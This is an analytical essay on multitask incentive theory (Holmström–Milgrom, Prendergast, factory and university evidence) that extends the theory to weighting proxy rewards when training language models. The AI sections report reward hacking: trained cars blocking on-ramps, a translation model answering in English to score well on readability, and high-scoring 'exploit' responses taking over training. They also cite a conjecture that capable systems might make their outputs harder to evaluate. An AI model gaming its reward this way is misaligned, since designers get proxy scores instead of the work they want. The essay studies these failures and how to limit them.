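The model predicts how agents respond to weights and which weights a sensible principal will choose. Researchers can test the first kind of prediction by changing people's pay and measuring what they do. The second kind is harder because a firm's choice of pay scheme also depends on things that outsiders rarely see, such as how much freedom the employee has.

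### Do noisier measures get lower weights?

In the one-task formula, w = 1/(1 + rcσ²), the weight falls as noise increases, so people whose results depend heavily on luck should have weaker incentives. Prendergast (2002), in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives*, reviewed studies that looked for this pattern, counting only results that were statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

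| Group | Usual measure of incentives | Studies finding weaker incentives at higher risk | No clear relation | Stronger incentives at higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | Share of the firm that the executive holds | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Sharecroppers | Share of the crop that the farmer keeps | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Franchising | Whether an independent owner runs the outlet | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The results for executives are evenly split, and those for the other two groups mostly contradict the prediction. (Franchisees keep most of what their outlets earn, so they have stronger incentives than salaried managers.) Counting studies doesn't measure effect sizes, and it gives weak studies the same weight as strong ones. But the prediction does badly enough that a better count would be unlikely to support it.

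Prendergast's explanation starts from a construction company with projects in Canada and Armenia. The company knows how to do business in Canada, so it tells its manager there what to do, checks that he does it, and pays him a salary with a small bonus. It knows little about Armenia, so it lets the manager there make the decisions and ties his pay to the project's profit. The manager with the riskier project therefore has the stronger incentives.

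For example, suppose there are two ways to run a project, and their returns vary independently around the same average with a standard deviation of σ. The manager knows which is better, but head office doesn't. If he always picks the better one, the firm gains 0.56σ on average compared with choosing at random. A manager paid for his hours would pick whichever he enjoys more, so the firm has to pay on output to get this gain. If that costs 0.4 more than supervising him, and he has only slight preferences of his own, output pay is worthwhile once σ exceeds 0.71. With three ways to run the project, the threshold falls to 0.47, so Prendergast also expects more output pay in complex jobs.

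Some evidence supports the steps in this argument. Prendergast lists eight studies of franchising, all of which found that chains franchise more when outlets are hard to supervise, for example because they are far from headquarters. Two other studies found that employees with more discretion get more performance pay. C. H. Hanumantha Rao found in 1971 that tobacco farmers in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh were more likely than rice farmers to pay a fixed rent and keep the whole crop, even though tobacco was riskier. Rao attributed this to rice land being suitable for little else, which left rice farmers with few decisions to make when prices changed.

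Prendergast's model defends the broad idea that firms choose incentives sensibly, but it does not confirm the trade-off between risk and incentives. Everyone in the model is risk-neutral, so firms don't have to pay workers extra to accept noisy pay. To confirm the trade-off, a study would have to find that among people with the same discretion, those with noisier measures get lower weights.

Prendergast cites one study that comes close, by Francine Lafontaine in 1992. She found significantly more franchising in riskier businesses and slightly lower royalty rates, though the royalty result had a t-statistic of only 1.4. Prendergast takes this as support for his model, since risk seems to affect the decision to delegate differently from the terms offered afterwards. But franchisees normally pay royalties to the chain, so a lower rate would strengthen their incentives. The royalty estimate is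 therefore, at most, weak evidence against the trade-off between risk and incentives.

The delegation argument also has an exception, because uncertain settings may make measures easier to game. A surgeon paid on mortality rates might turn away risky patients, which colleagues would notice more easily in routine appendectomies than in experimental surgery. Prendergast concludes that if gaming increases fast enough with uncertainty, output pay must become less attractive as uncertainty grows. His formula implies this only over a middle range of uncertainty, because the firm cannot lose more from gaming than the value of the effort it hoped to encourage, whereas the gain from letting the agent choose keeps growing with uncertainty.

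Daniel Ackerberg and Maristella Botticini suggested in 2002 another possible explanation for the missing trade-off: farmers who mind risk less may end up growing the riskier crops. Suppose a cautious farmer with r = 4 grows a crop with a variance of 0.25, and a less cautious one with r = 0.5 grows a crop with a variance of 1. With c = 1, the formula gives them weights of 0.5 and 0.67. A researcher who could not observe their attitudes to risk would conclude that more noise leads to stronger incentives, even though both contracts follow the formula.

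Executives can also choose how much risk their firms take. *Managerial Incentive Problems and Return Distributions* (Szalay and Yokeeswaran, 2014) shows that when a manager chooses both effort and risk, differences between managers can make incentives and risk rise together. It also shows that ignoring the choice of risk biases estimates of the relation towards zero, which could explain why so many studies of executives found none. One remedy is to use a measure of risk that the manager does not control. John Garen tried this in 1994 with the research intensity of the firm's industry, and found a negative but statistically insignificant relation.

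Another problem is that most of these studies measured the volatility of the business, while the σ² in the formula is noise in the performance measure. Michael Raith argued in 2003 that the two can have opposite relations with incentives. Anderson and Schmittlein's study of electronics firms, mentioned under asset ownership, illustrates the difference. Prendergast records it as finding no relation with risk, but it found that the difficulty of measuring each person's sales best predicted whether a firm employed its own sales force. That result fits the model better than the volatility studies do, although misalignment as well as noise can make sales hard to measure.

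### Does rewarding one task draw effort from others?

When tasks compete for an agent's time, a reward for one should reduce his effort on the others. This is hard to test because researchers have to observe the neglected task without the workers noticing. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, did so in five factories in Fujian, China, with 126 workers who did simple manual jobs such as packing clocks and alarms. The factories recorded how much each worker produced, but they inspected at most 5 percent of the goods and did not trace defects to individuals. The researchers secretly hired inspectors to trace defects to the workers responsible.

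Each session lasted about three days. After a period of normal work, half the workers received a letter offering a bonus for every unit above an hourly target, and the other half received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. The groups then swapped. The bonus was generous, around 40 percent of base pay.

Workers traded quality for quantity when offered the bonus. Output was about 16 percent higher with the bonus than with the encouraging letter alone. The average defect rate, as a share of possible mistakes, was 0.9 percent before the letters, 1.2 percent with the encouraging letter and 1.6 percent with the bonus.

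The size of the quality loss is less certain. The headline estimate, that the bonus raised the defect rate by 72 percent compared with the encouraging letter, comes from a regression on the logarithm of the defect rate. About a quarter of the hourly records had no defects, and zero has no logarithm, so Hong and colleagues added a ten-millionth to every rate. On that scale, a change from no defects to a rate of 1 percent counts about 17 times as much as a change from 1 to 2 percent. Comparing the simple averages gives a rise of about a third, with a p-value of 0.06.

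The experiment also doesn't show that the bonus was a mistake. If each item can have only one error, the bonus added about 16 items and 0.7 defects for every 100 items that workers produced with the encouraging letter. A defect would have to cost as much as the work on about 25 items is worth to cancel the gain in output, or somewhat less if we also count the extra effort. A defect could cost that much if a packing error spoils an expensive device, but the study did not measure profit.

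The results also depended heavily on how the factory normally paid its workers:

| Usual pay | Output with encouraging letter | Output with bonus | Defect rate with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat hourly wage | +21% | +50% | Significant rise |
| Piece rate | +1% (not significant) | +5% | No significant change |

The percentages compare output with normal work. In the published version of *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) likewise find a significant loss of quality only among workers on a flat wage. They attribute this to workers on piece rates already being close to the most they could produce. The usual quadratic cost of effort does not predict this, because it implies that a given increase in the weight changes effort by the same amount whatever the weight was before. Hong and colleagues have to assume that marginal cost rises ever more steeply.

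The comparison between the two groups is also the weakest part of the design. The researchers randomized the order of the letters but not the usual form of pay. Three factories paid flat wages and two paid piece rates, so other differences between the factories could have contributed to the result. The bonus applied only above a target that averaged 24 percent more than normal output. Workers near their limit might have ignored it because they did not expect to reach the target.

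Several studies have found little or no diversion of effort. In one of the same factories, Tanjim Hossain and John List had earlier paid quantity bonuses for tasks where managers could observe quality, and found no loss of quality. Raj Chetty and two colleagues paid referees of an economics journal to submit their reports on time. The referees worked faster and made equally good recommendations to the editor, who knew their identities. Their anonymous reports to the authors became slightly shorter.

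Hong and colleagues conclude that people neglect an unrewarded task mainly when nobody can see them doing so. The model can accommodate this, because a worker who expects his manager to remember poor quality is in effect rewarded for quality even if his contract puts no weight on it. But this makes the theory harder to refute, since a researcher who finds no neglect can always suspect a hidden reward. The evidence for the explanation is also indirect, because it comes from comparing studies that used different tasks.

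In an experiment by Omar Al-Ubaydli and colleagues, people on piece rates did higher-quality work than people on a flat wage. Their explanation, described in Organizations and Markets' *Piece Rates and Multitasking* (2015), is that workers do not know how well their employer can monitor them. When the employer offers a piece rate, workers infer that it can measure their work, so they take more care with all of it. The linear model leaves out this effect because its agent already knows what the principal can measure.

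### Teaching and research

Universities provide a natural test because research is easier to count than good teaching. In the early 1990s, the University of Rochester's business school changed its incentives to shift effort from research to teaching. Brickley and Zimmerman (2001), in *Changing incentives in a multitask environment*, found a substantial and almost immediate jump in teaching ratings. Thiele reports that research output fell at the same time. The model predicts this pattern for competing tasks, but the evidence comes from one school, and anything else that changed there could have contributed. Higher ratings may also partly reflect work that pleases students without teaching them more.

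De Philippis (2021), in *Multi-Task Agents and Incentives*, studied the opposite change, a strengthening of incentives for research. Professors moved effort away from teaching. The incentives also led less able researchers to leave, and these professors tended to be weaker teachers too. Average teaching quality therefore need not fall, even if every professor who stays puts less effort into teaching. The model misses this because it takes a single agent as given and leaves out who applies for the job or quits.

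The same substitution can happen within research. Erina Ytsma used data on all German academics and found that performance pay raised the number of publications by 14 to 18 percent, but not the number of highest-quality ones. Academics of medium ability published no more than before and produced fewer high-quality papers. Performance pay also attracted more productive academics, another selection effect that the model leaves out.

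Comparing individual professors can give a misleading answer to the same question. Education Next's *Are Great Teachers Poor Scholars?* reports no relation between teaching quality and research quality among tenured staff at Northwestern University, and infers that the two are not substitutes. But research can take time from teaching even if the best researchers are also good teachers. Differences in ability raise the correlation and competition for time lowers it, so a correlation of zero is compatible with considerable substitution. De Philippis, for example, finds that the two abilities are positively correlated and that effort still shifts from one task to the other.

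Evidence from schools is mixed. Hong and colleagues summarize experiments in Kenya and India in which performance pay for teachers improved the rewarded results without harming the unrewarded ones. The model predicts this if the tasks do not compete, or if doing one makes the other easier. Hong and colleagues also report an experiment in which financial rewards harmed the unrewarded work of low-achieving students but not of high-achieving ones. *Multitasking, Learning, and Incentives*, which describes this experiment in fifty public schools in Houston, proposes another reason why rewards might reduce effort. Students who try harder may discover that they are less able than they had thought, and then give up. So a fall in effort after a reward is introduced does not always mean that effort has moved elsewhere.

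### Do firms limit or balance misaligned measures?

A firm that follows the weight formulas will put less weight on a misaligned measure, or add other measures to correct for it. To test this directly, a researcher would need to know what each task is worth to the firm and how each measure responds to each task, and many firms don't know this themselves. Hong and colleagues note that very few studies have examined how competing tasks affect the contracts that firms choose. They single out Margaret Slade's 1996 study of how links between tasks affect the incentives that one firm gives another.

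When financial results are noisy, the general formula usually shifts weight towards other measures, such as an evaluation of the manager's individual performance. In accounting research, Robert Bushman and colleagues tested this for chief executives in 1996, and Christopher Ittner, David Larcker and Madhav Rajan tested it for annual bonuses in 1997. Prendergast reports that Ittner and colleagues found the predicted pattern in a simple regression, but that it was no longer statistically significant in their full sample once they allowed for the possibility that noise and the choice of measures influence each other.

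According to Szalay and Yokeeswaran, the estimate by Bushman and colleagues was not significant with either measure of risk. It had the predicted sign when they used the variance of share returns and the opposite sign when they used the variance of accounting returns, which are closer to what bonuses usually reward. Szalay and Yokeeswaran also list the results of Ittner and colleagues as positive, whereas Prendergast describes the simple relation as negative. This is probably because one description refers to the weight on individual evaluation and the other to the weight on financial results. These studies varied the noise in the measures and not their congruence, so we could have learned little about misalignment from them even if their results had been strong.

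Firms sometimes respond as the theory suggests. Bartel (2013) studied an international law firm that moved from strong individual incentives towards rewards for leadership because it worried that lawyers were neglecting work that mattered for long-run profit. Team leaders then spent more hours on non-billable work and passed billable work to their teams. The Rochester business school also changed its rewards to change how effort was divided. IZA World of Labor's *Multitasking at work* notes that firms often add measures to balance their incentives, which makes pay plans more complex.

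These cases show that employers worry about misalignment and that changing the weights shifts effort, but not that the new weights are close to the best ones. To judge that, the law firm would have to know how much an extra hour of leadership adds to its long-run profit compared with an extra billable hour.

Holmström uses the example of Wells Fargo to show what can happen when a firm keeps strong incentives on a misaligned measure. Some managers opened unauthorized accounts as their sales goals tightened, and the bank's penalties were about 70 times what it had earned from the accounts.

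One case shows that a large and experienced firm can choose a very bad pay scheme, so we cannot assume that the schemes we observe are the best available. It also shows that the damage can far exceed the revenue involved. We cannot use it to estimate how often strong sales incentives lead to fraud, because the case is famous for having gone wrong. Other banks may have set similar goals without a scandal, and they would not be cited as examples.

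It is also unclear how much of the damage came from misalignment. The bank set goals, and an employee just short of a goal can gain far more from one false account than an employee on a flat commission would. A linear scheme with the same measure might have led to less fraud. Misconduct followed tighter goals, which suggests that the pressure to meet them was at least part of the cause. Comparing branches whose goals tightened at different times would give much stronger evidence, especially if the comparison also counted the accounts that customers wanted.

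## Does the theory apply to training AI systems on several rewards?

Developers of language models face a version of the principal's problem. They want a model to give good responses, but no program can compute how good a response really is. They therefore train the model on proxy rewards, such as the result of an automatic test or a rating from a second model that imitates human judges. If they use several proxies, they can combine them in a weighted sum.

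During training, the model writes responses to a set of prompts, a program scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. If R lists the proxy scores of a response, its total reward is w·R. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the model's starting behaviour, so training aims to maximize

average of w·R − β × KL

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities of responses are from the old ones, and β is the strength of the penalty. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, use the known solution to this problem as their baseline:

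new probability = old probability × exp(w·R/β)/Z

For each prompt, Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. At β = 2, if one response scores one point more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of about 1.65.

### What corresponds to what

| Linear model | Training |
|---|---|
| Principal | Designer |
| Agent | Model in training |
| Tasks | Possible responses |
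| Effort on a task | Proportional change in how often the model gives that response |
| Cost of effort | Penalty for leaving the starting behaviour |
| Curvature of the cost | β |
| Sensitivities of a measure | Each response's score, relative to the average |
| Value vector | Each response's true value, relative to the average |
| Fixed payment, risk aversion, floor on pay | None |

As the last row shows, a salesperson must prefer the job to his other offers and needs compensation for risky pay, but a trained model has no wage, no other offers and no dislike of variance, so the charge (r/2)w′Σw disappears. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, an early attempt to apply the economics to AI, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) observe that the designer sets the model's goal, so it may seem to need no incentive, but a conflict of interest arises when the reward she writes down differs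 from what she wants. They argue that such errors, like gaps in contracts, are routine and unavoidable because nobody can think of every circumstance and some outcomes are too hard to specify.

Giving an AI system a higher reward also takes no money from its designer. The worst-case arguments for linear pay assume that pay comes out of the principal's profit, and Holmström and Milgrom's 1987 argument assumes that the agent has a particular attitude to risk. Neither gives a designer a reason to use a weighted sum of rewards.

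### The best weights for a small change

The weight formula has a close equivalent when training changes the model only slightly. The derivation below is from the training objective, not from experiments.

Let U be the true value of a response and let S = w·R be its total reward. When S/β is small, exp(S/β) is about 1 + S/β, and dividing by Z subtracts the average. The solution becomes

new probability ≈ old probability × (1 + (S − average S)/β)

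Multiplying by U and adding up over responses gives the change in average true value, Cov(U, S)/β. For small changes, the KL divergence is half the average squared proportional change, or Var(S)/(2β²), so the penalty is Var(S)/(2β). If the designer counts the penalty as a cost, she wants to maximize

(Cov(U, w·R) − ½Var(w·R))/β

This has the same form as the surplus of a risk-neutral firm. Let C be the covariance matrix of the proxies and let c list their covariances with U. The best weights are

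w = C⁻¹c

which are the coefficients from regressing true value on the proxies. The designer should reward the model with the best linear prediction of true value that her proxies allow.

If the designer could reward U itself, the expression would equal Var(U)/(2β). With the best weights on the proxies, it equals that amount times the regression's R², the share of the variance in U that the proxies explain. R² therefore takes the place of the squared cosine. If the designer instead fixes how far the model may move, the same ratio of weights is best, but her gain is the square root of R² times what she would get by rewarding U itself. Baker's and Budde's indices also differ by a square root.

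Regressing a firm's past results on its measures usually gives the wrong weights, because employees do not vary their effort at random. A language model samples its responses at random, and the penalty is based on the sampling probabilities. The designer can therefore sample responses from the starting model, pay people to judge them carefully, and regress their judgments on the rewards.

But she must compare responses to the same prompt, because Z cancels any score that all the responses to a prompt share. A judge that gives high marks to every answer to an easy question could correlate well with quality across a whole dataset without helping the model improve.

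Suppose a rating by a judge model has a correlation of 0.6 with true value. The length of the response has a correlation of 0 with true value but 0.5 with the rating, because the judge likes long answers. With all three standardized to a variance of 1, the equations are

w₁ + 0.5w₂ = 0.6

0.5w₁ + w₂ = 0

The best weights are 0.8 on the rating and −0.4 on length. They achieve 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of the attainable gain, compared with 0.36 for the rating alone. Length has a negative weight for the same reason that the bank's count of unused accounts does.

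If a designer can use any function of the proxies, not just a weighted sum, the same calculation implies that she should reward each response with the average true value of all responses that have the same scores. This reward is a weighted sum only if average true value changes linearly with the scores. For example, if longer answers are better up to a page and worse after that, no fixed weight on length can reward extra length up to a page and penalize it beyond that.

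### Random errors and persistent errors

In the linear model, all noise costs the principal something because the agent dislikes risk. In training, an error's effect depends on whether the error changes each time the program scores the same response.

Suppose an automatic checker accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 10 percent of wrong ones, at random each time. A correct answer earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one earns 0.1, so the difference is 0.8 instead of 1. The designer can restore the difference to 1 by raising the weight on the checker's reward by a quarter. Random errors make each training step less reliable, so the model needs more steps, but correct answers still earn more on average. Li and colleagues cite a study by Plesner and others in which noise of up to 20 percent left results within one point of training with a noise-free checker.

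A learned judge can also make the same mistake every time it sees the same kind of response, and training then makes those responses more common. This persistent error is misalignment, even though it looks like noise in a table of scores. Suppose a judge's score is the true value plus a persistent error, and the two are unrelated and each have a variance of 1. Training on that score can achieve only half the attainable gain. Having the same judge score every response ten times would not help, but averaging the scores of ten such judges with unrelated persistent errors would raise the share to 0.91.

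If each response is scored only once, the regression can't distinguish random error from persistent error. Suppose one proxy has only random error, another has only persistent error, and both errors have the same variance as true value. The two proxies then look equally good, and the regression gives each a weight of ⅓. The better weights are 1 and 0, because the first proxy equals true value on average. Using ⅓ and ⅓ loses 22 percent of the attainable gain. The designer can avoid this mistake by scoring each response many times and regressing on the averages.

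The distinction also changes the advice about competing tasks. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply Holmström and Milgrom's argument to a self-driving car. It's fairly easy to reward a quick arrival and hard to reward courtesy to other drivers, so they suggest a weaker reward for speed may be necessary. Suppose speed and courtesy are equally valuable. In the car's starting behaviour, each has a variance of 1, and their correlation is −0.5 because fast trips tend to be rude.

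| Courtesy score | Weight on speed | Weight on courtesy | Share of attainable gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, or with random error only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| With persistent error of variance 1 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| None | 0.5 | – | 0.25 |

Their advice holds if the courtesy score has persistent errors or if there is no such score. If the score is merely erratic, the designer should keep the reward for speed unchanged and train for longer. If courtesy were worth three times as much as speed and nothing measured it, the best weight on speed would be −0.5.

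### When the correlations change

The derivation is limited mainly because it uses correlations from the starting behaviour. If true value and the proxies have a joint normal distribution, the formulas hold exactly at any β and the correlations never change. But a real reward may overrate a few odd responses that the starting model almost never gives.

Suppose half the starting model's responses are good, with a true value and score both equal to 1, and nearly all the rest are poor, with both equal to −1. One response in a thousand is an exploit, which has a true value of −5 but a score of 5. The correlation between score and true value is 0.95. The table shows how the exact solution changes as the designer weakens the penalty.

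| β | True value predicted for a small change | Actual true value | Share of exploits | Correlation after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.3% | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 1.1% | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.26 | 9% | −0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.94 | −4.13 | 85% | −0.99 |

The approximation is good at β = 4. At β = 0.5 the model mostly produces exploits, an extreme case of reward hacking, in which a model scores well on the proxy without doing what the designer wants. The designer would have had little warning, because a sample of 300 responses from the starting model has a 74 percent chance of containing no exploit, and the proxy would then look perfect.

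*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) calls a reward a proxy if it correlates positively with true reward under the starting behaviour. It defines reward hacking as training on a proxy that leaves the model with lower true reward than it started with. In one example, a traffic simulator rewards average speed. Higher speeds go with shorter journeys among human drivers, but the trained cars learned to block the on-ramps so that traffic on the highway could move freely.

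They also derive a guarantee, which Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, sharpen. Let ρ be the starting correlation and let g be the gain in the proxy, with proxy and true value measured in standard deviations. The gain in true value is then at least

ρg − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − g²)

where χ² is the average squared proportional change in the probabilities of responses. The first term is the gain that the correlation predicts. The second allows for the part of true value that the proxy misses, which could fall as far as the remaining change in behaviour permits. For small changes χ² is close to g², so the second term almost vanishes and the guarantee agrees with the derivation above. In the exploit example, the true gain equals the guarantee at every β, so no better guarantee is possible from ρ, g and χ² alone.

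Laidlaw and colleagues argue from their version of the guarantee that designers should penalize χ² instead of KL. At β = 1, exploits are 88 times as common as before. They account for 7.5 of a total χ² of 8.0, but only 0.39 of the positive contributions to a KL divergence of 0.61, so a penalty on χ² would discourage them much more strongly. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that keeping a model near its starting behaviour, as either penalty does, also limits how much it can learn.

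Capping the scores would also help. If the exploit could score no more than a good answer, the model would reach a true value of 0.99 even with a negligible penalty. A checker that only accepts or rejects answers caps scores in this way. If 40 percent of a model's answers are correct at the start and another 10 percent are wrong but accepted, the formula implies that weakening the penalty raises accuracy towards a limit of 80 percent.

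The formula treats each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for all of them. Li and colleagues show that when a checker accepts a wrong answer on one prompt, that answer can become more common on other prompts, and when the checker rejects it, the answer can become rarer. Two checkers with the same error rate can therefore have different effects, because repeating one error across many prompts is more dangerous than making the same number of unrelated errors.

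In long tasks, even a small error in the reward can change which behavior is optimal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example with a final goal worth M and an intermediate step worth nothing in itself. After reaching the goal, the agent must wait a very long time before it can try again. If a proxy reward gives M/20 for being at the intermediate step, the agent maximizes it by staying there forever.

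### Resources that move without limit

Earlier, in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) showed how a reward can help at first and do harm later. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. The reward includes only some of these attributes.

Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Suppose the reward covers only revenue and engagement, and the system starts with 1 unit of each and 7 units each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources evenly from diversity and well-being to revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when all four amounts are 5, and then falls.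 If no amount can be negative, the total ends at 14.1, with no diversity or well-being left.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that any incomplete reward can eventually lead to an arbitrarily large loss. The theorem requires that pushing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one attribute missing from the reward can fall far enough. An agent in the linear model only neglects unrewarded tasks, but the system in their model reduces the unrewarded attributes to increase the rewarded ones. Their system is also not penalized for moving far from the starting point, as it would be with the KL penalty.

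They also find that a small enough improvement in the reward from the starting point always improves the person's position, provided the reward covers the attributes with the highest value per unit of resources and the system wastes nothing. The designer can then choose a new reward for the new position. With the regression weights, this would mean sampling from the partly trained model, judging the new responses and estimating the weights again. In the exploit example, a fresh sample at β = 2 would show that the correlation had already fallen to 0.49.

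### Is reward hacking inevitable?

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) make the stronger claim that any trained system will neglect the qualities its evaluation does not cover, whatever the training method. They reason that quality has more dimensions than any evaluation can measure.

In their model, an AI system divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities, with diminishing returns to each. A unit of quality i is worth bᵢ to the designer and adds mᵢ to the reward. The reward drives a fraction λ of the system's behaviour, and the rest follows the designer's own goals, which the system has absorbed. It therefore acts as if quality i were worth λmᵢ + (1 − λ)bᵢ. Dividing by the true value gives their distortion index:

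Dᵢ = λmᵢ/bᵢ + (1 − λ)

If the evaluation does not cover a quality, mᵢ is zero and the index is 1 − λ, its lowest possible value. Wang and Huang prove that if all qualities respond to effort in the same way, the system puts too little effort into the qualities that are not covered.

For example, suppose three qualities of an answer are equally valuable, λ is ½, and each quality is twice the square root of the effort spent on it. The ideal is one unit of effort on each.

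| Quality | Value | Reward | Distortion index | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 1.1 | 1.05 | 0.92 |
| Pleasant tone | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.87 |
| Brevity | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 |

The answers are too flattering and too long, and they lose 7 percent of the attainable value. The example also contradicts a corollary by Wang and Huang that a system puts too much effort into any quality with an index above 1. Accuracy has an index of 1.05 but gets too little effort, because the budget is fixed and tone has a much higher index. Only relative values of the index matter. Even the ranking of effort by index holds only if the qualities are equally valuable, a condition that appears in the proof but not in the corollary.

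A larger problem is that the claim of inevitability doesn't follow from the paper's axiom about evaluation, which requires only that evaluation report fewer numbers than there are qualities. A single score equal to the sum of accuracy, tone and brevity meets that condition, and a system trained on it would divide its effort ideally. In the linear model, too, one measure is enough if it responds to every task in the right proportions, as customer spending did in the sales job. Wang and Huang get their result by also assuming that every quality beyond the number of reported scores gets no reward.

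They anticipate the objection that one overall score could cover everything, and reply that a single score lets the system improve in only one direction and leaves all the others uncontrolled. But in the linear model, one direction is enough if it is that of the value vector, because changes at right angles to that vector are worth nothing to the principal.

No real score will have exactly the right proportions, so some distortion is almost certain. That distortion comes from inaccuracy in the score rather than from having too few scores, and a slightly misaligned score causes very little loss. A designer therefore cannot judge whether she has a serious problem from a theorem that shows only that the loss is above zero.

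Wang and Huang also argue that distortion grows without bound as AI systems gain more tools. Pairs of tools can interact, so 10 tools could create 55 qualities to check, one for each tool and each pair, and 100 tools could create 5,050. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of qualities covered falls towards zero. Their assumptions imply this fall in coverage, but not the growth in distortion. If the qualities are equally valuable, with λ = ½ and the same square-root returns, and each covered quality earns a reward equal to its value, the loss is 5.1 percent when the evaluation covers half the qualities, 3.5 percent when it covers a tenth, and 0.5 percent when it covers a hundredth. The loss shrinks because the reward affects fewer qualities and the system's absorbed goals guide the rest.

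The prediction is right if designers put the same total reward on fewer qualities. The loss is then 45 percent at a tenth and 80 percent at a hundredth. Developers could also reward the final outcome of a task, such as whether a finished program works. That outcome reflects many interactions between tools, so developers don't have to list them.

The paper's most useful point is that an AI designer can examine her measure. A firm can hardly see how a customer forms a rating, but a designer can alter a response and see how the score changes. She still has to work out what each quality is worth. Wang and Huang also conjecture that a sufficiently capable system would start to make its outputs harder to evaluate. The linear model does not cover this because it treats the measures as fixed.

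### Combining the work of several copies

A designer whose rewards cannot produce the result she wants may be able to get it by dividing the job among several copies of a model. In *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026) study a designer who gives copies of one model different prompts and merges their outputs. They treat each prompt as a reward that depends on only a few broad features of the output and never falls when a feature improves.

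Suppose she wants a reading list that is half machine learning and half economics, and a general survey counts as 0.6 of a paper on each subject. If she rewards both subjects equally, she gets a list of surveys, because it scores 0.6 on each subject and the list she wants scores only 0.5. If she raises the weight on one subject to more than 1.5 times the other, she gets a list on that subject alone. No pair of weights produces the balanced list. She can get it by asking one copy for machine learning and another for economics, and taking half of each list.

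Merging can also remove faults. If a model cannot produce useful material without some error, but two copies make different errors, keeping only what they agree on may leave the useful part. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan prove that merging makes new outputs attainable only if one of two conditions holds. Either no single copy could produce the merged output, or, for each copy, the merged output contains a kind of content that the copy left out or escapes a constraint that limited the copy.

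This resembles Corts's teams, where a firm regains control over two tasks by giving each to a different person. However, the model is about prompting a finished system, not training one on weighted rewards, and it assumes that the designer knows which output she wants.

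## What have experiments shown about combining reward signals?

Many recent experiments on combining rewards use a training method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses and a program scores them. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training makes that response more or less likely. Developers with several rewards usually add them up before calculating the advantage.

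### Rewards on different scales

When rewards are added together, the one that varies most has the most influence on the total. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two unrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5. Their sum has a correlation of 0.98 with the second reward and only 0.20 with the first. Dividing each reward by its standard deviation before adding them makes both correlations 0.71. MO-GRPO does this within each group of responses.

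In the linear theory, the scale of a reward doesn't matter if the designer chooses the weights well. For unrelated rewards, the regression weight on each is proportional to its correlation with true value divided by its standard deviation. Standardising and then adding therefore gives the right weights only if all the rewards are equally good guides. Suppose one reward has a correlation of 0.8 with true value and the other has 0.2, and the designer chooses the best overall strength in each case:

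| Rule | Share of attainable gain |
|---|---|
| Best weights | 0.68 |
| Standardise each reward, then add | 0.50 |
| Add directly, when the better reward varies five times as much | 0.68 |
| Add directly, when the worse reward varies five times as much | 0.12 |

Standardising the rewards avoids the outcome in the bottom row, but the designer still has to decide which reward to trust. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights can be wrong when rewards differ in priority or reliability, and they leave the choice of weights to later work.

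The main experiment comparing GRPO with MO-GRPO trained three small language models to translate English into readable Japanese. One reward scored accuracy, and the other, which varied more, scored readability. With GRPO, the readability score of a Llama model rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model answered in English, which contains no difficult Japanese words. A separate judge, GPT-4o-mini, preferred its translations to those of the untrained model 36 percent of the time. With MO-GRPO, both scores rose slightly and the judge preferred the trained model 69 percent of the time. The other two models also did better with MO-GRPO than with GRPO.

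In another experiment, a program chose repeatedly among 50 options. Three rewards measured each option's value with random errors whose standard deviations were about 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO learned more slowly than MO-GRPO, but misalignment can't explain this, because on average all three rewards rank the options in the same order. The large random errors in the first reward obscured the information in the other two. As the theory predicts for random errors, standardising the rewards makes the total a better measure of an option's value, raising its signal-to-noise ratio about sevenfold with the distributions Ichihara and colleagues used.

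Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, also standardise each reward within its group, and then standardise the total across the training batch. They give another reason for standardising the rewards separately. Suppose a model writes two responses, and each is scored 0 or 1 on two rewards. If one response earns neither reward and the other earns one, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If the better response earns both rewards, its advantage is still 0.71. Standardising each reward separately doubles that to 1.41, so training reinforces a response more strongly when it earns both rewards than when it earns only one.

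Liu and colleagues trained models to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for the right format. Averaged over five runs, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 32.8 percent accuracy with GDPO and 30.2 percent with GRPO. It used the right format 81 percent of the time with GDPO and 76 percent with GRPO. The gains were smaller for a model twice the size. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) has since used GDPO to train a model that uses a search engine.

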